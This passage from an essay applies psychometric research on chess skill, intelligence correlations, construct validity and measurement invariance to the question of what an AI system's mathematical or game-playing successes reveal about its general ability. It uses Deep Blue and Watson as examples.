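Chess is a good place to test the prediction, because players have numerical ratings and psychologists have given many of them intelligence tests. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled the results of 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, 0.22 with comprehension-knowledge, 0.25 with short-term memory and 0.24 with processing speed. At the average correlation of 0.24, each ability accounts for about 6% of the variance in chess skill. When the researchers sorted the tests by content instead, the correlation was 0.35 for numerical tests, 0.19 for verbal ones and, surprisingly for a board game, only 0.13 for visual and spatial ones.

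These correlations are about half as large as those usually found between mental tests. Even in people, then, chess skill is a weaker sign of general ability than an ordinary part of an intelligence test, although the founders of AI thought chess was near the core of human intellect.

The correlation between fluid reasoning and chess skill was 0.32 in samples of young people and 0.11 in samples of adults. It was also 0.32 among unranked players but 0.14 among ranked ones. Burgoyne and colleagues caution that these comparisons overlap. All the adults were ranked and most of the young people were not, and the studies measured ranked players' skill by their ratings but nearly all unranked players' skill by a test of chess problems, so the data can't show whether age, skill or the choice of measure made the difference.

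The correlation for full IQ tests looks even weaker, at 0.10, and could easily be due to chance. But it rests on just six correlations, and one of them, from an elite group of young players, was −0.51. Without that group the figure is 0.24, in line with the rest.

### Why correlations shrink among the best

Ranked players can be more intelligent than other people even if the correlation among them is low. The correlation is low partly because of restriction of range. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, and a researcher studies only people more than two standard deviations above average on one of them. These people differ so little on that ability that the correlation within the group is only about 0.19. Yet their mean on the other ability is still 1.2 standard deviations above the population average.

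In the chess studies, ratings in the ranked samples had an average standard deviation of 148 points, compared with 200 for the rating system. The standard correction for this narrower spread raises the correlation for ranked players from 0.14 to about 0.19, which closes less than a third of the gap to 0.32. But the correction accounts only for differences among rated players, who are already a select group.

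Selection also affects who plays at all. In the five chess studies that reported full IQ scores, the average was 120.5. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports from another meta-analysis that chess players scored half a standard deviation higher on cognitive tests than non-players. For someone who has just heard that a stranger is a strong player, the comparison with non-players is the relevant one. The correlation among ranked players is relevant when comparing two of them, and it implies that the stronger player is only barely more likely to be the more intelligent.

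Spearman pointed out that university students are a misleading group for a similar reason. By that age, people have chosen the subjects that serve their purposes and divided their effort accordingly, so their results no longer show how abilities correlate when everyone studies every subject. Nearly all experts have specialised in the same way.

Apart from these statistical effects, abilities may really be less closely related in more able people, a pattern psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* gives the example of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, whom researchers divided into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. A single dimension accounted for 43.6% of the variance in seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. If all seven tests were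 equally related, those shares would correspond to average correlations of about 0.34 and 0.26. The same proportional drop would lower a correlation of 0.5 to 0.37. For a person at z = 4 on one ability, the best guess for their z-score on another would then fall from 2.0 to 1.5.

Most of the evidence supports the law. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review of 51 studies with 264,300 participants, found that the evidence mainly supported it in both children and adults, with effects large enough to matter in practice. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, pooled 408 studies from a hundred years of research and also found support for it.

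Some researchers doubt this pattern. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at the ages of 7, 9 and 10. The shared dimension was stronger in the less able half at every age, but the difference was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed by simulation that the pattern can appear without any real difference in how abilities are organised. Illness, low motivation or trouble with the language can lower all of a person's scores together. Those people then end up among the low scorers and raise the correlations there. This is a serious objection, but it is hard to know how much of the effect it explains. Whether the difference is real or due to these disturbances, the correlation in a mixed population probably overstates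 how closely abilities go together among exceptional people.

Expertise might also weaken the connection if specialised knowledge lets people get round the limits of their general ability, as the psychologist Anders Ericsson argued it does in experts. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, note that most tests of this idea in adults have found instead that knowledge and general ability both help, and neither replaces the other. In their own data on 17,979 American children, they found some evidence that a strong specific ability can make up for lower general intelligence.

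### Following gifted children for decades

Chess studies mostly compare players at one point in time, but in the 1970s researchers began finding exceptionally able children and following them into middle age. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers 1,650 people who were in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning at age 13. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. These rates are far higher than in the general population, and two of the three occupations have little to do with mathematics.

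Other studies come closer to z = 4. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) followed 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% on tests of cognitive ability before age 13, or at least 3.7 standard deviations above average. *Composing Meaningful Lives* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2023) compared 334 people who had scored at that level with 525 people who had been top doctoral students in science, engineering and mathematics. At age 50, the two groups had similarly extraordinary records of creative work and professional standing. Tests taken before age 13 had identified people who became about as accomplished as those whom universities selected in their twenties, after years of demonstrated work.

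This is strong evidence that scores keep predicting achievement even among very high scorers. It is weaker evidence that high scorers are good at many things, because people tend to choose work that suits their strengths, and someone with a single great talent can have a distinguished career without being good at much else. The top 1% also differed from other children in ways besides their scores, probably including their families and schools.

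The studies follow able children to see what they achieve, whereas a person who hears about a proof infers ability from the achievement. Even if many able children become accomplished, most accomplished people may not have been exceptional children.

### Whether training makes people generally abler

The correlation between chess and intelligence could arise because more intelligent people take up chess and do well at it, or because playing chess makes people more intelligent. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by teaching children chess and then testing them on something else. Improvement on one task that results from training on another is called transfer. Transfer is near if the tasks are closely related, such as driving two different cars, and far if they are only loosely related, such as chess and reading.

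Sala and Gobet's results look encouraging at first. Children who had chess lessons did 0.38 standard deviations better in mathematics than those who had none, and 0.25 better in literacy. Music lessons had an overall benefit of 0.16, and exercises in working memory (holding information in mind while using it) had one of 0.12.

Most of the benefit disappears in better experiments. If one group gets lessons and the other gets nothing, the novelty of the lessons and the expectation of improvement may raise scores. A fairer comparison gives the other group a different activity. Music lessons had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations when the other group did nothing, but 0.03 when it did something else. For working-memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study made the fairer comparison, and it found an effect of 0.10. Working-memory training did produce near transfer,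 improving performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations even in the fairer comparison.

In a later paper, *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) conclude that the overall effect of far transfer is nil. *Near and far transfer* disputes this for music. It reanalyses Gobet and Sala's 2020 meta-analysis of musical training and reports a significant benefit after correcting what it calls an inconsistent exclusion of near-transfer results, but it still describes far transfer as rare.

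Research on chess expertise suggests that strong players know tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, knowledge that is of no use away from the board. So chess skill is mainly a sign of abilities the player already had, and only because those abilities help people learn the game. If someone could learn the same patterns without much general ability, we could infer little from their chess about the rest of their mind.

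### Three explanations of the positive manifold

People who agree about the correlations still disagree about their cause. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of how test scores vary together, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that makes them vary together. The evidence for psychometric g is overwhelming, but whether psychological g exists is still disputed. The answer affects what to expect of a mind that did not develop as human minds do.

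The common-cause explanation, which goes back to Spearman, is that people differ in one underlying capacity that affects everything they do. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate it with a set of poor thermometers whose readings rise and fall together because they all respond to temperature. Their main criticism is that, after a century of research, researchers still don't agree on what the capacity is. Candidates include mental energy, mental processing speed and a particular brain network.

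If human abilities are correlated because they all draw on one capacity, success at a hard task is a sign of broad ability only in a mind that has a similar capacity and uses it for everything. Suppose people differ mainly in how efficiently their nerve cells work. A mind without nerve cells might still have some general resource of its own, but the correlations among human abilities would not be evidence that it does.

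Van der Maas and colleagues favour a different explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_i x_j / K_i.

Here x_i is the current level of ability i, a_i is its rate of growth, and K_i is the limit that genes and environment would set if it grew alone. M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

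x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j,

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. In a case with just two abilities that help each other equally, with strength c, and whose limits vary equally but independently, the correlation between them is 2c/(1 + c²). With c = 0.25 that is 0.47, right in the usual human range, although nothing in the model is a common cause. In fact, a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings predict exactly the same table of correlations, so no amount of factor analysis on such a table could tell them apart.

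*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. But the theory also predicts that abilities become more closely correlated as children grow up, and the evidence for that is poor. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* found only a negligible increase in adolescents, and Bardach and colleagues found that loadings on the general factor stayed about the same from kindergarten to fifth grade.

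According to mutualism, how closely an unfamiliar mind's abilities correlate depends on how it learned them. A mind that learned a single ability in isolation could be superb at it and poor at everything else. If its abilities had a long time to build on each other, they might correlate as strongly as they do in people, or more so.

According to the overlap explanation, tests correlate because they draw on some of the same mental processes. If two tests each depend equally on 100 independent processes and share 50 of them, their scores will correlate at 0.5. Tests can therefore correlate even if no single process matters for all of them. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed such a theory in 1916. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* summarises the modern version by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, in which tests draw on general processes more often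 than on specialised ones, and the overlap is mainly in the general processes.

Critics object that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with the general factor, and that two obviously similar tests, repeating digits forwards and backwards, often correlate only modestly with each other. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how solid these findings are. They think common causes, mutualism and overlap may all play a part, which seems likely.

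If people who do well at one task tend to do well at others mainly because the tasks use overlapping mental processes, then success at one task predicts success at another only to the extent that a person or program uses the same processes for both. People use attention and working memory both to play chess and to plan a journey. A chess program that wins by searching millions of positions may use nothing that would help it plan a journey.

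The closest evidence about other kinds of mind comes from animals. Ilić and Gignac cite reports of a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer, so it evidently does not depend on language or schooling. But these animals have brains related to ours, and their abilities also developed together as they grew up, so any of the three explanations could apply to them too.

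## Whether a human test keeps its meaning when a machine takes it

A machine may solve a task without the processes that people use, so researchers need to ask what its success measures before they ask which other abilities go with it. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. In the 1950s, they set out what would count as evidence that a test measures such qualities.

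### How psychologists justify a test score

A construct is an ability or trait that a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of its construct. The classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A tester who only wants to predict sweating needs only this correlation. But if the tester concludes that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat.

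More evidence can help decide between anxiety and ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense the person is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career plans. Anxiety would explain this pattern and ambition would not. Cronbach and Meehl use the term nomological network for the relations that a theory predicts between a construct, other constructs and observable behaviour. The tester can keep an interpretation while the predicted relations hold, but must give it up if they repeatedly fail.

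How impressive a task looks is not evidence of a system's general ability. A thermometer measures temperature better than a hand does because its readings fit into a network of physical laws, even though a column of mercury doesn't look like heat. We can't work out what else a system can do just because its proof of a famous theorem looks like the work of a great general intelligence.

Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of what a score means, not of the test itself. A score depends on the questions, who answers them and the circumstances, so testers have to check whether its meaning holds for each new group. Even if the International Mathematical Olympiad is an excellent measure of mathematical talent in teenagers, it may measure something else in language models.

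### Four kinds of evidence

Content validity is how fully a test's tasks cover the ability it is meant to measure. The Olympiad has six problems, which the organisers know can all be solved in a few hours with school mathematics. They cover contest mathematics reasonably well but are a poor sample of mathematical research.

A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same construct. If chess is a good test of reasoning, chess skill should correlate closely with scores on other reasoning tests. In the human studies that Burgoyne and colleagues pooled, the correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning was only 0.24.

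A test has discriminant validity if it does not correlate closely with tests of different constructs. Chess also does badly by this standard, at least as a test of fluid reasoning, because it correlates just as closely with short-term memory and processing speed.

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome people care about. For an AI system's Olympiad score, that outcome might be progress on open problems. The mathematician Litt (2026) notes in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems went from a gold-medal score to resolving major open questions in about a year. That is encouraging, but it is a single sequence of events, and estimating criterion validity would require the Olympiad scores and research results of many systems.

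Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough bounds on how much of the variance in a test's scores reflects its construct. Suppose creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic. Then at least 16% of the variance (0.40 squared) comes from something other than creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then at least 36% probably does reflect creativity, which puts the true share between 36% and 84%. This calculation requires many test-takers, so nobody can do it for a single achievement like the Riemann proof.

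### Proof as a sample of mathematics

The Riemann proof's content validity as evidence that Claude is a better mathematician than any person depends on how much of mathematics consists of proving things. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that proof is only one part of mathematics, and not the most interesting part. Computers took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century, and over the last 40 years they have taken over much of symbolic manipulation, such as solving equations. Mathematicians moved on to other work. Ord thinks the work of asking good questions and opening new fields would remain even if AI completely automated proof.

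He argues that no machine could find good questions by trying every possible statement, because the statements that would fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that took only a microsecond to prove a true statement, or to judge whether a statement was interesting, could not get through them all. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without first generating all the bad ones.

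Ord also tries to measure how much a question contributes. A theorem that answers a yes-or-no question contains only one more bit of information than the question, so nearly all of the information was already in the question. But information is a poor measure of work. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state, and its one-bit answer took 167 years to find.

The argument about new fields seems stronger. Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. The mathematician Bessis (2026) describes something similar in his own research in *The fall of the theorem economy*. For one of his best theorems, the hard part was finding the right definitions, and the proof then took only a few pages.

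Ord wrote in August 2026 that there was very little evidence either way on whether AI systems can do these things, partly because nobody had a good benchmark for asking questions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) replied in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that one could make the same point by saying that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, without these abilities. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a week later. Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems before that year.

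Patel argues well that a system can be enormously useful without the missing abilities. He adds that they matter less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little about theory for its own sake. This is part of his case for expecting superintelligence by 2030. But his reply supports Ord on content validity, because if a system can solve a Millennium problem without being able to ask good questions, then solving one is not evidence that it can ask them. Litt assumes that AI will soon be superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics. He may well be right, but the evidence would have to come from something other than proofs of conjectures that people had already posed. Claude's suggestion of a long chain of theta lifts may be a small piece of such evidence, since it looks more like a new idea than a routine step.

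### The process behind the score

In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson divided construct validity into two parts. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer the questions. Nomothetic span concerns how strongly the scores correlate with other measures. *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* explains that researchers study construct representation by comparing questions and nomothetic span by comparing people.

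Some tests ask people to continue series of numbers such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. If people do this by finding the rule and keeping the last few numbers in mind, series with more complicated rules should be harder, and a researcher can check whether they are. To assess nomothetic span, the researcher compares the scores with those on other tests. In *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, two versions of such a test correlated at 0.60 and 0.66 with a short test of general ability, or at 0.79 and 0.84 after a correction for measurement error.

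A program could match a person's score on a number series test and still differ in what makes a series hard for it and in how its score relates to general ability. Suppose it looks up each series in a huge database. It would fail on any series missing from the database, however simple the rule. A bigger database would raise its score without improving it at anything else, so the scores of such programs would not correlate with general ability.

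The first problem of the 2025 Olympiad is a milder case. The experimental language models solved it with algebra instead of a picture. They earned full points, as a student with a perfect answer would, but those points were not evidence that the models could reason about pictures.

Nomothetic span is the pattern of correlations between scores on a test and other measures, so it describes a group of test-takers rather than a single machine. Even in a group, a correlation can be undefined. Programs that can only play chess all score zero on verbal reasoning, so there is no variation to correlate with their chess scores. Language models do vary on both, and their scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but these correlations don't show whether the models use the same processes as people.

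### Equal totals with opposite strengths

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two groups, so that equal scores mean equal ability. Psychologists usually check it between groups of people, as in *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, which concerns a common intelligence test for children. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply the idea to language models. They write a test-taker's score on question i as

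X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i.

This is the factor analysis equation, with loading λ_i and error ε_i, except that ξ, the test-taker's level of the construct, replaces g, and there is an added intercept α_i. The intercept is the expected score when ξ is zero, and zero usually stands for the average level. A test is invariant if two test-takers with the same ξ have the same chance of each possible result, whichever group they belong to.

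To test this, researchers fit the model to both groups and add requirements one at a time, checking whether the fit gets clearly worse. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* gives the usual order:

1. Configural invariance: the same questions measure the same factors in both groups.
2. Metric invariance: each question also has the same loading in both groups.
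3. Scalar invariance: each question also has the same intercept, so members of the two groups with equal ability do equally well on it on average.

An invented example illustrates what can go wrong. A group of people and a group of machines take a test with ten picture puzzles and ten long calculations. These are the average numbers of correct answers:

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles | 9 | 3 |
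| Long calculations | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

If the test measured a single ability in the same way in both groups, equal average totals would mean equal average ability, and the groups would also do equally well on each kind of question. They do not, so the tie depends on the mix of questions. With fifteen puzzles and five calculations, people would average 15 and machines 9, and with the opposite mix the averages would be reversed.

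A person who solves one of the calculations can almost certainly do the puzzles too, because nearly everybody can. Assuming the same of a machine would usually be wrong, unless the few machines that can do the puzzles are also the best at calculations.

The averages do not show how badly invariance fails. If only the intercepts differ, a tester cannot use the total score to compare machines with people, but could still use it to compare machines with each other. If the loadings also differ, the same gain in ability raises people's and machines' scores by different amounts. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument* reports that many theorists require equal loadings before they will say a construct has the same meaning in two groups.

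Personality questionnaires have mostly failed tests of invariance between people and language models. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard questionnaire in 2023. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers did not have the five-factor structure found in people. Sühr and colleagues point out that average scores can still look human, because a model that gives the same answer to every question ends up near the middle of the scale, where most human averages are. An ability test may well do better because it has right answers, but equal averages for people and models would not prove that it does.

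### What is hard for people and easy for machines

The invented machines exaggerate a pattern that AI researchers have noticed in real ones. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been improving at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people are not yet very good at it.

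If Moravec was right, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Prestigious tasks would then be a biased sample, because people choose ones that they find hard, and a machine's success at one would be weak evidence that it can do things people find easy.

Language models resemble people more than the programs Moravec knew did, because they learn from what people write. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites research in which questions kept much of their human order of difficulty when language models answered them, although how much varied widely between subjects and tests. ChatGPT 3.5 had shown no correlation with human difficulty on the school mathematics problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used. Moravec's observation therefore does not always hold, and anyone who relies on human difficulty has to check whether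 it predicts difficulty for the model and subject at hand.

Language models also misjudge what is hard for people. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested how well several models could predict the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. All of them struggled to identify the hard questions, and GPT 5.4, the most advanced, tended to underestimate difficulty.

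### Memorised answers and shortcuts

A test can also mislead when some test-takers have an advantage unrelated to what the test is meant to measure, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness. His example is a sight-reading test in which a musician happens to know the piece by heart. A language model has the same advantage if its training text contained a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination.

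*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how models did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, so contamination had probably raised their GSM8K scores. Scores can rise by more than the underlying ability even when developers act in good faith, because developers competing on a popular benchmark keep the methods that happen to suit it. Cronbach and Meehl cite a rule about coaching that applies here. A test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, but a poor one if coaching improves only the score.

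Shortcuts can also come from the way people design exams. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Because it does not allow calculators, its problems use convenient numbers, so a model could do well on them and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

The Riemann proof has neither problem, as there was no proof to memorise and Lean does not accept shortcuts. But even a genuine success can depend on the conditions of the test. Standard theories of testing treat a score as true ability plus random error, which averages out over many questions. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that this doesn't suit AI systems, because their performance shifts systematically with the wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding text. Adding more questions will not remove such a shift if they all use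 the same settings. The Riemann proof was produced under unusually favourable conditions, with weeks of expert prompting.

Some scores are too low for similar reasons. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a particular format, so a correct answer may be marked wrong because of a misplaced bracket.

### How benchmark designers justify their claims

With the help of 29 experts, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% took at least some of their questions from easily available data. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

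Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers were generous enough to count a paper that merely suggested its design captured users' intentions better. Only 35% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, which is the obvious first step towards convergent validity. The review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without presenting them at these conferences, and two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately. Designers may also have become more careful since 2024. Still, the gaps are too large for these caveats to explain.

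In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2026) wants researchers to draw up a network of predicted relations before they write a benchmark. For reasoning, he would start with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities. It specifies the narrow tasks that belong to reasoning, such as continuing a sequence or planning several steps ahead, and predicts that reasoning correlates with other abilities such as working memory. Researchers would then check whether those relations hold in language models. This is easier than testing people because a language model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired.

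Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may differ from the human one. He rejects a stricter view, which he attributes to the psychologist Denny Borsboom, that a construct must exist inside the test-taker and cause the scores. Researchers who look inside language models have mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, so few claims about a model's reasoning could meet that standard today.

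### Connecting one result to the next

People usually get from a benchmark score to a decision through several inferences. They might infer from a high score that a model reasons well, from its reasoning that a product built on it can do legal research, and from lawyers' checks that the final work will be reliable. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that there may be good evidence for each step but none for the whole chain. The evidence for each step may concern a different system, different users or a different outcome, and a shared label such as "legal reasoning" hides the difference. In one case he describes, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

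The name "Claude" can likewise hide differences between results. Suppose a company has good evidence that one Claude model saves its programmers time. The Riemann proof does not show that the model behind it would save them even more, because the two results concern different models, different work and different kinds of human help.

Reynolds also uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations always fit several incompatible generalisations. The Riemann proof fits the descriptions "good at reasoning", "good at number theory" and "good at anything Lean can check" equally well. More proofs in number theory would not help to choose between these descriptions, but a task for which they predict different results, such as planning a laboratory experiment, would.

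### Whether machines should take human tests at all

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead. They want researchers to develop new tests for AI systems, measuring traits that may overlap with human ones or be entirely new. Freiesleben replies, in effect, that people will keep understanding words like "reasoning" in the human sense, so it is safer to start from that meaning and find out where it fails.

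A broader objection is that standards from human testing may not suit machines. Response time, for example, reflects effort and fluency in people, but Jo and Wilson note that a language model's delay often depends on hardware and network traffic. Similarly, a mathematician who wants a correct proof has no reason to care whether the system found it the way a human would. Cronbach and Meehl made a related point about the practical use of tests when they wrote that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on a block test predicts something the employer does care about.

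A machine can be very capable even if it fails every test of invariance with people, as the objection says. Failing means only that human norms do not apply to its scores. But invariance does matter when someone reads a gold medal or a famous proof as a sign of broad talent, because they are applying human norms.

Tests made for machines would not remove the problem either, because a test can also measure different things in different models. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a widely used benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average across questions counts law almost six times as much as chemistry, although there is no reason to think law is a better indicator of general intelligence. A model that is somewhat better at law can therefore outrank one that is much better at chemistry. The weighting would hardly matter if the models that were better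 at law were always better at chemistry too.

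## How the way a system was built limits the inference

A test can measure different things in different AI systems, partly because developers build them differently. Some teams design a program for one task, while others train a model for many tasks and then try it on a famous one. Generally, the more the developers prepared a system for the famous task alone, the weaker its success is as evidence of its ability on other tasks.

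Success on a task is weaker evidence of general ability when developers prepared the system for that task, because the preparation could also explain the success. Suppose that without special preparation, broadly able systems solve a certain problem 20% of the time and narrow ones 1% of the time. A success then multiplies by 20 the odds that a system is broadly able. If developers spend years preparing systems for that one problem, the rates might rise to 90% and 75%, and a success would multiply the odds by only 1.2. A prepared system may still be broadly able, but its success is little evidence of that.

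Preparing for a hard task could itself make a system more able in general, as people hoped chess lessons would do for children. This is a serious possibility for language models, but it was impossible for the early chess machines, which did not learn in any broad sense.

### Deep Blue

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat every player. He thought unbeatable programs might come, but "They will be programs of general intelligence", and they might be bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry. Davis, a computer scientist, quotes this in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the world champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1996. Davis expected that a little more speed and fine-tuning might soon produce a program that could beat every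 player. Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe how such programs work in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their detailed example is Stockfish, a later champion program, but Deep Blue had a very similar design. The program gives each position a score by adding up features that people chose, each multiplied by a weight:

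score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ.

Here φ₁ might be the number of extra rooks White has and φ₂ how exposed White's king is. With weights of 5 and −1.5, a position where White is a rook ahead but has an exposed king (φ₂ = 1) scores 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

The program then searches through possible moves and replies, assuming that each player will choose their best option. Suppose White can play move A or move B. After B, Black's two replies lead to scores of 1 and 2, so White can count on at least 1. After A, the first reply the program examines leads to −1. The program can then reject A without examining Black's other replies, because this one already leaves White worse off than B would. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets the program look much further ahead in the same time.

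Nothing in this design would help with another kind of task, because the features it weighs, such as an exposed king, describe chess positions. Deep Blue could not even answer elementary questions about chess. Davis's examples include what checkmate is and whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. The program could generate every legal bishop move, but it could not state or use a general fact about bishops.

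The method was a little more widely useful than the program. Programmers used it to build strong players of shogi, or Japanese chess, but had to supply new features and adaptations for that game. The method did not work for Go, a game in which players surround territory with stones. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found successful rules of thumb for Go.

Hofstadter wrongly inferred what a machine would need to win at chess from how people play. Davis thought Hofstadter was still right about something deeper. Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, noticing where the machine was weak and exploiting it, and Davis argued that a reasoner who can do this is immeasurably more creative and adaptable than one who cannot. That claim is consistent with the 1997 result, which shows that a machine could win at chess without this ability. Winning at chess is therefore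 not evidence that a machine has it.

### Watson

The American quiz show *Jeopardy!* looks like a much broader test than chess because its clues are in ordinary language and can be about almost anything. IBM's Watson beat two of the show's champions in 2011. For each clue, Watson searched a large store of text, generated several hundred candidate answers and rated them with more than 50 scoring programs.

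One clue was about a man who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974. Watson might find the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A scorer that counts matching words rates Ford and Nixon about equally, but one that analyses the grammar rates Nixon higher because Ford pardoned him. IBM's researchers used past questions with known answers to train the program that combined the scores.

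Some of this carried over. In 2010 the researchers tried the system on factual questions from TREC, a research competition, and it answered 51% correctly. After they adapted it to those questions, it answered 67% correctly, nearly as good as its performance on *Jeopardy!* clues. But TREC questions are similar to *Jeopardy!* clues, since they also have short answers that a program can find in text.

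IBM then sold Watson for Oncology, a product that recommended cancer treatments. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that the recommendations were based entirely on training by doctors at one New York hospital, who told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics. It took nearly six years to cover seven types of cancer. A Texas hospital spent more than three years and $60 million on a similar adviser before giving up. The trade magazine MM+M reported that by 2018, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or scaled back their cancer projects with Watson.

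Cancer care lacked most of what had made the quiz manageable for a computer. Medical records are full of abbreviations, errors and shorthand, and for many patients nobody knows the best treatment. STAT's reporters watched three specialists decide, with very little evidence, what the system should recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Lynda Chin, who had led the Texas project, said that even 10,000 patients with lung cancer were too few to reveal useful patterns.

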